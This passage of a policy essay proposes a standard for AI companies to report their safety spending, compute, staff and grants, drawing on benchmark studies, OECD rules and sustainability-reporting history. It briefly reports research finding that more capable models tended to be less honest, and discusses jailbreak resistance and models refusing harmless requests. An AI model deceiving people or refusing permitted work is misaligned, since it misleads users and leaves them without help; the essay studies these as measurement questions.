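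An outsider should look for a company's own figures before estimating anything. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, begins its assessment with the technical problems of AI safety. A month before it filed to sell shares, Anthropic used *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to describe how it divides its compute. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

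This percentage and Anthropic's $5.6 billion compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 can be used to roughly estimate what the company spent on safety compute. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Gan also calculates from the share filing that at least 73% went to uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, though this includes free users and the company's internal use. If research and development took 60% to 73% of the bill, and safety took 6% of that, safety compute cost roughly $200 million to $245 million in the quarter.

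This estimate assumes that one week in July was typical of the three months before it. It also leaves out salaries, which may matter more for safety than for other research. Anthropic cautioned that safety research's share of compute does not directly measure the total effort, because such research usually needs less compute than training frontier models (reported by IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Still, the calculation gives a better idea of Anthropic's spending than counting its papers could.

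### Support for outside researchers

The Future of Life Institute also collected evidence of how companies support safety researchers outside their own staff. Several companies take part in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors.

| Company | Grants | Credits for using its models | Mentoring | Special access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Funding for its research fellows | Usually $1,000 | Its own four-month fellowship; MATS | A few partners that test models before release |
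| OpenAI | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute | Up to $1,000 | MATS | Trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | $5–15 million a year, from a third-party page | None listed | MATS | Possible for recipients of the same grants |
| Meta | None found | None found | None found | Outside testers, before it released Muse Spark |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found | None found |
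| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | None found | None found | None found | Models that anyone can download |

Adding grants, credits and mentoring together would be a mistake. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant has the same face value as 7,500 of its largest standard credit awards, but a grant can pay a researcher's salary, while credits only buy use of OpenAI's models. Credits may also cost the company much less than their face value if it has idle computers. Mentoring takes staff time, and the institute's evidence includes no figure for the hours.

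Access to models is even harder to value. Mistral came last in the institute's overall ranking, but anyone can download several of its models and examine how they work. Anthropic does not allow the public to do this with Claude. Companies have commercial reasons to release models this way, but doing so still helps outside researchers.

Money in shared funds can be counted more than once. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pools money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. In one round, 11 recipients got more than $5 million between them, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If all four companies included that $5 million in their own reports, readers adding up the reports would count $20 million, four times the real amount, and would credit the companies with money that partly came from philanthropists.

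### Tracing Google DeepMind's grants

The largest yearly sum in the table has the weakest source. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a "Google DeepMind AI Safety Research Fund" that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, but links to a grants page on aisecurityandsafety.org, not to Google DeepMind. Another grants directory, Granted AI, removed its entry for a fund of almost the same name because it could not confirm the grant against an official source.

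Google DeepMind and three partners have announced a separate funding call that is easy to confuse with this fund. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) invited researchers to apply for up to $10 million in total, with support from Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* confirms the total and lists maximum grants of $300,000 and $1 million. The money is for research on how large numbers of AI systems behave together, one of the subjects on which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers.

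The $10 million call that Google DeepMind announced on 11 June 2026 cannot be the source of the institute's figure, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence eight days earlier. The amount is between $5 million and $15 million, but the other details don't match. The announcement describes a single call on one subject with a deadline in August, whereas the supposed fund is yearly, always open, and also covers alignment and research on models' inner workings. The announcement does not confirm the larger fund or give Google DeepMind's share of the $10 million.

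The same checks work for other claims of this kind. Anyone checking a figure can trace it to whoever first published it and consider how they could have known. They can then look for an announcement from the supposed funder and compare the amount, period, purpose and partners. Recipients' papers are another good test, because some should thank a fund that gives away at least $5 million a year. Until Google DeepMind or a recipient confirms the fund, an estimate should leave it out and record the joint call as up to $10 million, with the company's share unknown.

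### What an estimate can support

Public records are good evidence that some work exists. Google DeepMind gave the Future of Life Institute no staff number, but its 40 publications make it clear that the company has people working on safety. Having no publications is weaker evidence that a company does no safety work. Z.ai has none in the table, but it does have safety staff, who by the company's account work on product safety. Records can also show which subjects companies leave to others, and whether one company's published output is rising, provided the same rules apply throughout.

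Publication counts are a poor way to find out whether a company is keeping a promise about resources. OpenAI's count rose from two safety publications in 2023 to twelve in 2024, the largest proportional rise in the table among companies that published in both years, but OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. Papers often appear long after the work behind them, so the count could keep rising after the resources had gone. Anyone who used the count to check the 20% pledge would have concluded that OpenAI was doing well.

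## Defining safety work and measuring it

A company could report its safety work far more accurately than a count of papers does, because it has records that outsiders can only guess at. But it would first have to decide which projects to include. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon clearly belongs, unlike teaching it to write better advertisements. Projects that make a model both safer and easier to sell are harder to classify, and a company may well spend more on those than on pure safety research.

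### Sorting projects

Most projects can be classified with two questions. The first is whether the company intends the project to find, understand or reduce ways in which AI could seriously harm people. If not, the project isn't safety work. If so, the second question is whether the company also expects it to make its models more capable, cheaper or more attractive to customers. If it does, the project is mixed work; otherwise it is safety-only work. The company should write down its answers before the project starts, because it's easy to find a safety reason for a project that has already succeeded.

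| Project | Usual category | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying how models work inside) | Safety-only | Mixed if product teams use the tools to fix ordinary faults |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety-only | Mixed if they also measure a skill the company sells, such as finding software flaws |
| Training models to follow instructions | Mixed | Neither if the only aim is to please users |
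| Abuse filters | Mixed | Safety-only if they block rare, catastrophic misuse that ordinary customers never notice |
| Security | Mixed if it protects the model itself | Neither if it protects ordinary office systems |
| Legal compliance | Neither | Safety tests keep their own category even if a law requires them |

Security work serves both safety and the company's commercial interests, because a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards and the model is also the company's most valuable property. Compliance work needs to be classified carefully too. Lawyers' time spent on filings does not make a model safer, but a test for biological risk is just as useful after a state makes it compulsory. If the test were then reclassified as compliance, the company's reported safety work would fall even though the company was doing the same work.

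It is better for a company to report the full cost of mixed work, done only partly for safety, on its own line and let readers decide whether to include it than to estimate safety's share. No record could confirm or refute a claim that, for example, 40% of a company's instruction training was for safety. Mixed work is weaker evidence of what a company will give up for safety, because the company would probably have done much of it anyway. But it is no less valuable than safety-only work, and a company may adopt a safety technique faster if customers like the result.

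### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark is a standard test that anyone can run on different models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that a higher score on such a benchmark is often poor evidence that a company's project counts as safety work.

The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, a weighted average of its results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score captured about 71% of it. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%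 with each other.

| What a higher score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Fewer common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Conversation that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| More correct answers to hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Less discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| More resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
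| Less repeating of users' own opinions back to them | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined largely measured general capability. A company could improve its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, and then announce progress on safety. They call this safetywashing, and it can happen without bad intentions. They point out that people often accept a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it. GPQA is in the table because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but its questions are graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry.

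The correlations describe benchmarks, but a company has to classify projects. A team could make one model more truthful without improving anything else it does, even though truthfulness and capability usually rise together. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is a fair way to compare calibration techniques on a single model, but across different language models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. So a high correlation is a good reason to ask whether a project is mixed, but not proof that it is. Nor does a low correlation prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have one too.

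### Later tests of the finding

The basic result has held up on newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to scores on capability benchmarks than to scores on other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

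One of its examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from an easier version of BBQ as a measure of safety, when that version had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

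Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues found that neither tendency merely reflected general capability. A company that publishes a model's refusal score should therefore publish alongside it how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal score.

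Researchers have also designed tests to measure safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty (whether a model says what it believes) from accuracy (whether its beliefs are true). Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and a popular rating of general ability.

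Even the choice of scoring method can change how closely a safety test tracks general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and judge whether each was unsafe. Their results have a 71% correlation with a common test of general knowledge when accuracy on safe and unsafe records counts equally, but only 16% when the score covers just the safe ones. A worse problem is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

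A reporting standard should classify projects by their written purpose and expected benefits, not by benchmark scores. If a company quotes a score on a safety benchmark, it should also report the benchmark's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and the score a trivial strategy would get.

### How the OECD defined research

Research and development has equally vague edges, but governments have published comparable statistics on it for decades. They rely on the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the latest edition of a guide that has defined the term for more than half a century. An activity has to meet five criteria:

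- it aims at new findings;
- it uses original ideas;
- its outcome is uncertain;
- the organisation plans it and budgets for it;
- other people could use or reproduce the results.

People can still disagree about how to apply the criteria, so the manual also contains dozens of rulings on particular cases. For example, routine blood tests for medical checks aren't research, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is. By the same reasoning, inventing a test for deception in AI models would be research, but running the finished test on every new model would not be, even if researchers ran it.

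Some of the OECD's rulings are conventions. Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases before approval and a fourth afterwards. The OECD treats the first three phases as research, and the fourth only if it leads to a further scientific or technological advance. A statistician could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, but the figures are comparable because everyone draws it in the same place. A safety standard needs similar rulings on instruction training, abuse filters and anything else that companies would otherwise classify differently.

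The manual also has a useful rule for work with two purposes. If a country builds the first of a new line of icebreakers, partly for research and partly to break ice, only the extra cost of the experimental features counts as research. An AI company could apply this rule to large training runs. If it adds $5 million of safety experiments to a $500 million run, it should report $5 million as safety spending.

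A safety standard can't copy the manual completely, because research is only part of safety. Routine tests, filters and monitoring also protect people, but most of this work doesn't meet the manual's criteria. OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, would mostly be a running cost once it was built. Running costs also rise with the number of customers, so a company could double them without starting any new research projects. Companies therefore need to report running costs on a separate line.

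### Money

There are five main things to measure, and each needs a formula and records that someone could check.

| Measure | Formula | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay + compute + other direct costs + a share of overheads | Payroll, invoices and a code for each project |
| Compute | Chip-hours for safety projects ÷ chip-hours for all research and development | Computer logs with a project code for every job |
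| Staff | Each person's hours on safety work ÷ normal full-time hours, added together | Time records or managers' regular estimates |
| Publications | One point per work, divided among the organisations that wrote it | A list with titles, dates, authors and links |
| Outside funding | Cash paid during the year to independent safety researchers | Payment records and grant agreements |

Companies already have to follow accounting rules when they report spending on research and development. Under US rules, a company treats these costs as an expense in the period when it incurs them, according to KPMG's *Research and development* (2025). The total it discloses has to include a reasonable share of indirect costs. KPMG notes that the rules date from 1974 and have changed little since.

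The accounting rules don't require a separate figure for safety, since their purpose is to give investors a consistent total, and it makes no difference to profit whether a researcher spent the year on interpretability or on making training faster. A new rule will require public companies to show how much of each main expense line went on categories such as employee pay and depreciation. It applies to financial years that start after 15 December 2026, according to EY's *Disaggregation of income statement expenses* (2026). Readers will then be able to see how much of a company's research budget went on salaries, but not how much of that went to safety researchers.

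The accounting rules and the OECD's Frascati Manual also treat equipment differently. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on general-purpose chips for safety research and expects them to last five years. In its accounts, it would normally charge $200 million a year to research. Under the Frascati Manual, it would count the whole $1 billion in the year of purchase and leave out depreciation, so the chips would add nothing in the next four years. A safety report should follow the company's accounts, so that chips are counted the same way in its safety figure and its research total, and readers can check the total against the published accounts.

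The main weakness of spending as a measure of safety work is that it rises with pay as well as with the amount of work done. The Frascati Manual counts bonuses and stock options as labour costs, and these can be very large at AI companies. A company that paid one safety researcher $20 million a year would add about as much to its reported spending as one that hired 33 researchers at $600,000 each. This is a good reason to report pay separately, alongside a staff count.

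The simplest way to divide shared costs, such as offices and administration, is in proportion to staff. If safety teams make up 10% of the people in a building, the company assigns them 10% of the building's cost. The OECD suggests a similar rule for shared laboratories, and also allows companies to divide the costs by time or floor space.

### Compute, staff, publications and outside funding

A company should count only the chip-hours that safety projects used, because it could reserve chips for a safety team and leave them idle. It should convert those to hours on one named type of chip, because newer chips do more work per hour. The figure should cover the whole year, whereas Anthropic's covered a single week.

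The main weakness of compute as a measure of safety work, as Anthropic cautioned, is that safety research often needs little of it. The icebreaker rule works well for jobs that serve both safety and other purposes. If the company would have run the job without the safety work, only the chip-hours added for safety count as safety-only compute. If it ran the job for both purposes from the start, all the chip-hours count as mixed.

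Staff are easier to count fairly, because the OECD already has detailed rules for full-time equivalents. Nobody can count as more than 1, however many hours they work. People who spend less than a tenth of their time on safety, or about 20 working days a year, are normally left out. A team with one full-time researcher, one half-time researcher and one adviser who works on safety for one week of the year would therefore report 1.5.

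The OECD counts people by what they do, not by their job titles or departments. That approach would have made Z.ai's two answers to the Future of Life Institute easier to compare. The OECD also sensibly counts an accountant who works only for one research team as part of that team's staff, but treats the company's general accounting department as an overhead. But a staff count gives a new graduate the same weight as a chief scientist, and doesn't show whether either has the compute they need.

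A publication count should give one point to each piece of research, even if it produces a paper, a blog post and a software tool. If a company writes a paper with two universities, each of the three should get a third of a point, so the paper counts only once in total. The company should classify the paper by its contents, not by which team wrote it. Even with these rules, a publication count is the weakest evidence of effort among the five measures, because companies keep some work secret.

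Reports of outside funding should separate gifts from purchases. The OECD does this by asking what the funder gets back. A grant to a university that keeps the rights to its results counts as support for outside research. If a company pays a firm to test the company's own model, it is buying a service, and the payment belongs with its other testing costs. If several companies pay into one fund, each should report only its own payment, and a company that passes on someone else's money should leave it out.

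A cash total doesn't show how free the researchers were to choose their subject or publish unfavourable results, so the company should also publish the main conditions of its grants. It should report free credits separately, giving both their list price and what they cost the company to provide. The OECD likewise keeps donated equipment out of its spending totals but allows countries to record the equipment's market value separately.

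### A company with four safety shares

Take a fictional company that spends $10 billion a year, including $6 billion on research and development. It spends $300 million on safety-only work and $400 million on mixed work, all within the research budget. It can truthfully report any of these figures:

| What counts as safety | Share of all spending | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|
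| Safety-only work | 3% | 5% |
| Safety-only and mixed work | 7% | 11.7% |

The highest figure is almost four times the lowest, although nothing about the company has changed.

The best headline figure is safety-only work as a share of research and development, which is 5%. It leaves out the work the company has the most commercial reason to do anyway, and it compares safety with the other research the money could have paid for. A share of all spending depends too much on how many customers the company has. If a second company did the same research but spent $4 billion more on serving customers, its safety-only share of all spending would be 2.1% instead of 3%.

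The headline figure should always appear with the four amounts behind it ($300 million, $400 million, $6 billion and $10 billion), so that readers can calculate all four percentages. The amounts also make some changes easier to spot. If the company moved a $100 million project from mixed to safety-only, its headline figure would rise from 5% to 6.7%, but the combined figure would stay at 11.7%. The combined figure would not reveal whether a company had relabelled ordinary product work as mixed.

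For their figures to be comparable, companies would still need to state the period covered, which subsidiaries they included, and how they treated chips and pay in shares. They should also confirm that the total includes all the safety spending counted in the percentage. For example, if $100 million of the mixed work were the cost of running filters for customers, and so outside the total, the 11.7% would have to fall to 10%. Each company should list its largest projects with their categories, so that readers who disagree can reclassify them. If a company changes a definition, it should recalculate the previous year's figures.

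### The completed form

The company's report could fit on one page. Whether the public, a regulator or only an auditor should see each line is a separate decision.

| Resources for research and development | Safety-only | Mixed | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $300m | $400m | $6,000m |
| Pay, including shares | $150m | $120m | $1,500m |
| Compute | $120m | $260m | $4,000m |
| Other costs | $30m | $20m | $500m |
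| Share of research and development spending | 5% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Previous year's spending, same definitions | $200m | $300m | $4,000m |
| Compute used, in chip-hours | 48m | 104m | 1,600m |
| Research staff, in full-time equivalents | 250 | 200 | 2,500 |

| Other information | This year |
|---|---|
| All company spending | $10,000m |
| Running filters and monitors | $120m, not included above |
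| Cash grants to outside safety researchers | $20m, not included above |
| Credits for outside safety researchers | $5m at list price; cost the company $1m |
| Safety publications | 18 safety-only, 9 mixed |
| New models released | 4, of which outsiders tested 3 before release |
| Serious safety problems found before release | 14, of which the company fixed 11 before release |
| Serious incidents | 2 |
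| Largest safety-only project | Interpretability, $90m |
| Largest mixed project | Instruction training, $180m |
| Period and scope | Calendar year; all subsidiaries |
| Treatment of chips | Cost spread over five years, as in the accounts |
| Changes to definitions | None |

The previous year's line shows why a report needs both amounts and percentages. Safety-only spending rose by half, from $200 million to $300 million, but the whole research budget also rose by half, so safety's share stayed at 5%.

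The four percentages exclude the $120 million spent on running filters and monitors. Including it would raise the company's combined share of all spending from 7% to 8.2%. A reader may prefer that figure, but it is not a measure of research.

### Spending is not safety

A company could spend $300 million on safety and waste it, which is a fair objection to the whole form. But the figures can still show whether a company kept a promise about resources, and what it cut when money was short.

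They can also show how well a company equips its safety researchers. In the example, people who do safety-only work make up 10% of the research staff but use only 3% of the compute. That is 192,000 chip-hours each, compared with 640,000 for the average researcher at the company. The gap could be harmless, since safety work may need fewer chips. It could also mean that managers are turning down requests, as Kahn's sources said OpenAI's managers did to the Superalignment team. Adding a line for the chip-hours that safety teams requested and received would help to tell these explanations apart, although teams might learn to ask for more than they need.

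Readers need output and outcome measures to judge the results of the spending. Several of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index would work well as output measures, including tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders before release, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report faults).

The best measures of outcomes are ones that a company can't improve just by training a bigger model. Resistance to jailbreaks is a good candidate. The company could give outside experts the same number of hours with each new model and report how often they got past its safeguards. It could test honesty under pressure, as *The MASK Benchmark* does, and report both the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. It could also run the same model with and without a new safeguard to separate the safeguard's effect from any gain in capability.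 Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often abandoned this kind of comparison once a benchmark became popular, so a reporting standard should require it.

Some outcome measures get worse as models become more capable. For example, more capable models tend to know more about biological weapons, so if a company's new model is much more capable but no more useful to a weapon-maker, the company has probably achieved something even though its score hasn't changed. Incident counts depend on how carefully a company looks, so it should also report how much of its activity it monitored.

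It makes more sense to compare safety spending and outcomes side by side over several years than to divide one by the other and call the result efficiency. Research on controlling future models may have no effect on this year's incidents, so a company could improve its ratio by cancelling that research. If safety-only spending doubles and outside experts still break the safeguards just as quickly, someone should ask the company what the extra money paid for, and nobody would know to ask without the spending figure. The company may have a good answer, such as that the money went to long-term research or that attackers became much more skilled.

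## Deciding who must report and who sees the figures

A one-page safety report would be most useful if every large AI company filed it and anyone could read it. But some companies may refuse unless a law compels them, and publishing some lines could help a rival or an attacker. Whoever designs the standard has to decide whether to make reporting compulsory and who can see each line.

### Why companies might report without a law

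The best argument for leaving reporting voluntary is that a company that doesn't report its figures looks as if it has bad ones. The companies with the best figures therefore report first, and the others follow. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked it out in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose five companies spend 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% of their research budgets on safety. Readers know the five figures but not which company has which. Each company wants readers to think its figure is high, and can either publish the true figure or say nothing.

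| Silent companies | Readers' best guess for each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9% | 5% | 7% and 9% |
| 1%, 3%, 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 1%, 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | Nobody |

By the end only the worst company is silent, and readers can work out its figure anyway. This happens without a law, but only under certain conditions:

- readers can tell whether a published figure is true;
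- every company measures the same thing;
- publishing costs nothing;
- readers know that a company has the figure, and notice if it withholds it;
- readers agree that a higher figure is better.

AI safety figures fail most of these. If nobody can check them, the company that spends 1% can claim 9%. Readers who know this will discount every claim, so the company that really spends 9% gains little by telling the truth. Companies also measure different things. The fictional company whose safety-only share was 5% could truthfully report 11.7% by including mixed work, and so appear to be ahead of the company that really spends 9%. A shared standard and outside checks could fix both problems without forcing any company to report.

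Companies may stay silent because publishing helps rivals, and this is harder to fix. Suppose each company considers helping rivals as bad as having readers think its share is 2.5 percentage points lower. The 9% company still publishes, because doing so raises readers' estimate of its share by four points. The average of the silent four is then 4%, so the 7% company gains three points by publishing and does so too. The average of the last three is 3%, so the 5% company would gain only two points and stays silent. Readers go on assuming 3% for all three, which is too high for the company at 1%.

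Withholding figures also has to have consequences for a company, and so far the consequences have been small. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave the Future of Life Institute no staff count in 2026, and all three still finished in its top four. Some investors may even prefer a low safety figure, which would give the companies doing the most safety work a reason not to report it.

Voluntary reporting is a good way to try out definitions before a law fixes them. But it would probably miss the companies that outsiders most want to know about, so reporting should eventually be compulsory for the largest developers. A gentler form of compulsion is "comply or explain", which Britain has used for company boards since the 1990s. A company must either give the figure or publish its reason for not doing so, which at least makes omissions easy to notice.

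### How sustainability reporting became law

Reporting on companies' social and environmental effects took about 25 years to go from voluntary guidelines to law. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which the American non-profit Ceres helped to found in 1997, published its first guidelines in 2000. Any organisation could use them to report its effects on the world, whether or not those effects changed its profits.

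The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), founded in 2011, wrote its standards for investors instead. By 2018 it had standards for 77 industries, each covering the issues most likely to affect a company's finances. In 2021 the foundation behind the accounting rules used in most countries set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which took over SASB's work and issued its first two standards in 2023. The ISSB can't make companies follow them, but governments can, and more than 30 have adopted the standards or started to.

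Whoever writes an AI safety standard has to make the same choice of audience. A standard for investors would require companies to report safety work only so far as it affects their value, and could leave out research that mainly protects other people. GRI's approach fits safety contributions better, though it gives investors less reason to demand the report.

| Law or rule | Companies it was meant to cover | Position in early December 2026 |
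|---|---|---|
| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), 2022 | About 50,000 | In force, for far fewer companies |
| California SB 253, 2023 | Those with revenue over $1 billion that do business in the state | First reports were due on 10 November |
| SEC climate rule, March 2024 | Nearly every public company in the US | Never took effect; the SEC has proposed to rescind it |

The EU's CSRD covered both how sustainability issues affect a company and how the company affects people and the environment. California's SB 253 covers only greenhouse gases. Its supporters expected it to apply to more than 5,000 companies, though the state later estimated about half that number.

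### Where governments retreated

In February 2025, when the first companies had just begun reporting under the CSRD, the European Commission proposed cutting it back as part of a package called the Omnibus. The final law, adopted a year later, requires reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. By most estimates, that removes 85–90% of the companies originally covered, leaving perhaps 5,000 to 7,500.

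The Commission argued that paperwork was making European companies less competitive, and that large companies were passing the burden to small suppliers through questionnaires. Investor groups and environmental campaigners replied that they would lose data they needed, just after companies had paid to set up systems for reporting it. Both sides had a point. The EU's first detailed standards contained more than 1,000 data points, whereas the fictional AI company's form has fewer than 40 entries.

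The American rule didn't get as far. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026), the SEC adopted the rule and suspended it a month later, in April 2024, because of legal challenges. The SEC stopped defending it in court in March 2025 and proposed to rescind it on 29 May 2026. It took comments until 3 August and has apparently not yet held a final vote.

In announcing the proposal, the SEC (2026) wrote that disclosure rules should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" and cover what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A group of state financial officers agreed, according to West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*, which reported an estimate that companies would save more than $7.9 billion. But public pension managers told the SEC that compulsory reports gave them valuable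 information they couldn't always get elsewhere, according to Chemnick's (2026) *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, admitted to Newsday that the rule was imperfect but wanted the SEC to keep it because it would make companies' information consistent.

The SEC's objection is stronger for AI safety figures, because many people who want them hope to change what companies do. Protecting investors is a poor legal basis for that. A legislature can pass a reporting law with public safety as its stated purpose, without pretending that shareholders are the main readers.

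### Choosing who sees each figure

Reporting can be compulsory without all of it being public. A company could publish some figures, give a regulator more detail, and show its underlying records only to an auditor.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) give a useful method for deciding what to disclose and to whom in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which covers models that companies use for their own research and other sensitive internal work. For each kind of information, they set out what outsiders would gain from it and what harm disclosing it could do. They then look for a way to reduce the harm without losing the benefit, such as summarising or redacting the information, delaying its release, or reporting it confidentially to a regulator or to an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

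They would ask first for four items they think offer a lot of benefit for little risk or effort, including the safeguards on internal models and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. None of the four is about compute or staff numbers, since the paper is about model risk, but the same way of choosing what to ask for first works for safety contributions too.

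| | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research compute | Yearly average to the nearest half-point, six months after year-end | Chip-hours every quarter | Computer logs |
| Safety staff | Total to the nearest 10, or "fewer than 10" | Number in each team | Payroll and time records |
| Unpublished safety research | Number of projects, broad subjects and reasons for withholding them | Titles and summaries; urgent findings immediately | A sample of the full work |

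Compute shares would show whether a company was keeping a promise like OpenAI's, but they could also reveal its strategy. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company visibly moved compute into internal research, rivals might feel they had to speed up. A sudden fall in safety's share could have the same effect. Publishing a yearly average six months late would reduce this risk and still be soon enough to check a four-year pledge.

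Reporting a range also protects companies, but a wide range can hide large cuts. If a company only had to say that safety's share was between 1% and 5%, it could cut the share from 5% to 1% without anyone outside noticing. If it had to report the share to the nearest half a percentage point, a reported 3% could hide a cut of at most about 15%. Anthropic has already published its share for one week in July, so it evidently thought the risk of publishing was acceptable.

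Staff numbers are less sensitive. A total would help readers see whether a company's safety work was growing, and rivals would learn little from it. Publishing the number in each team is riskier, because it could reveal which problems the company considers most urgent and help recruiters target a small group. Given as a range, xAI's report of four people in 2025 would become "fewer than 10", which is still informative for a company of its size.

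Unpublished research needs the most care. If companies keep it secret, other researchers may repeat experiments that have already failed, but publishing some of it could help people get round safeguards. Charnock and colleagues distinguish safeguards, which catch misuse or misbehaviour, from methods of shaping a model's behaviour during training, whose publication seldom exposes a specific weakness. A company should therefore need a stronger reason to withhold research on training methods, and should release work on a safeguard once it has replaced that safeguard.

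If companies report a figure only to the regulator instead of publishing it, staff, customers and the compilers of rankings can't use it. The regulator could publish an industry total instead, but there are few large AI companies, and if the total covered only two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The regulator would also need staff who know what to ask about the figures.

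Confidential access is at least practical, since Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all let the evaluator METR study their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of risk. However, Charnock and colleagues would, for now, let companies decide most of what to make public. For contribution figures, the standard should decide what is published, because companies would otherwise publish the flattering figures and call the rest confidential.

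### Trade secrets and help to rivals

xAI has made the trade-secret objection most forcefully, against a different California law. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. In a court filing, xAI called it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime that hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

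The best reply to xAI is that two of its competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. But the summaries were general, OpenAI's especially, and the law doesn't define how detailed they must be. Vague summaries protect secrets by telling readers very little. A safety reporting standard partly avoids this trade-off, because a company can report an exact percentage without revealing how its research works.

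xAI also argues that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation. American courts do treat trade secrets as property, and Sokhansanj explains that such a claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before it was enacted, which helps xAI's case. A safety reporting law should therefore cover only financial years that begin after it passes. It could also let companies redact trade secrets from the public version, as SB 53 does, provided they mark each gap and give the regulator the full text.

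### Small companies and box-ticking

Reporting costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. If a report cost $1 million a year to prepare, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 10% at a start-up with $10 million. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the American government, asked the SEC in 2022 to study more thoroughly how climate-disclosure rules would affect them, according to its *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*.

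A company should have to report if it exceeds either a revenue limit or a much higher limit on yearly research compute. SB 53's main duties already start at $500 million in revenue, but a revenue limit alone would miss a well-funded start-up that trained a very powerful model before it had customers. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend that governments be able to change what is measured as well as update the number.

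Governments can also reduce the burden by settling the rules early. According to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), California was still changing its draft emissions regulation on 27 July 2026, only 15 weeks before the first reports were due. Charnock and colleagues expect AI companies to bear most of the cost of reporting on internal models at the start, when they set up their records. The same is probably true of project codes for safety work.

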